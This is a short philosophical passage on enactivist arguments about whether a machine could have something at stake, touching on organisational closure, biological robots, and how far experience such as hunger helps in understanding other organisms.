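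Whether a machine could have something at stake depends on what enactivists require. If they require organisational closure, a machine that built and repaired its own parts might qualify. Some people would call such a machine alive. It would then still be true that only living beings have something at stake, but "living" would no longer mean "biological". Roli and colleagues are open to a limited version of this, suggesting that robots made from biological cells might overcome the limits they see in algorithms.

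Enactivists have their strongest case where understanding means knowing what something is like from experience. Someone who has been hungry knows something about hunger that a description may not convey, and this may help her understand a starving dog. It helps less with an aphid, which may not feel anything. She shares mainly metabolism with a bacterium, and she cannot feel her own enzymes working.
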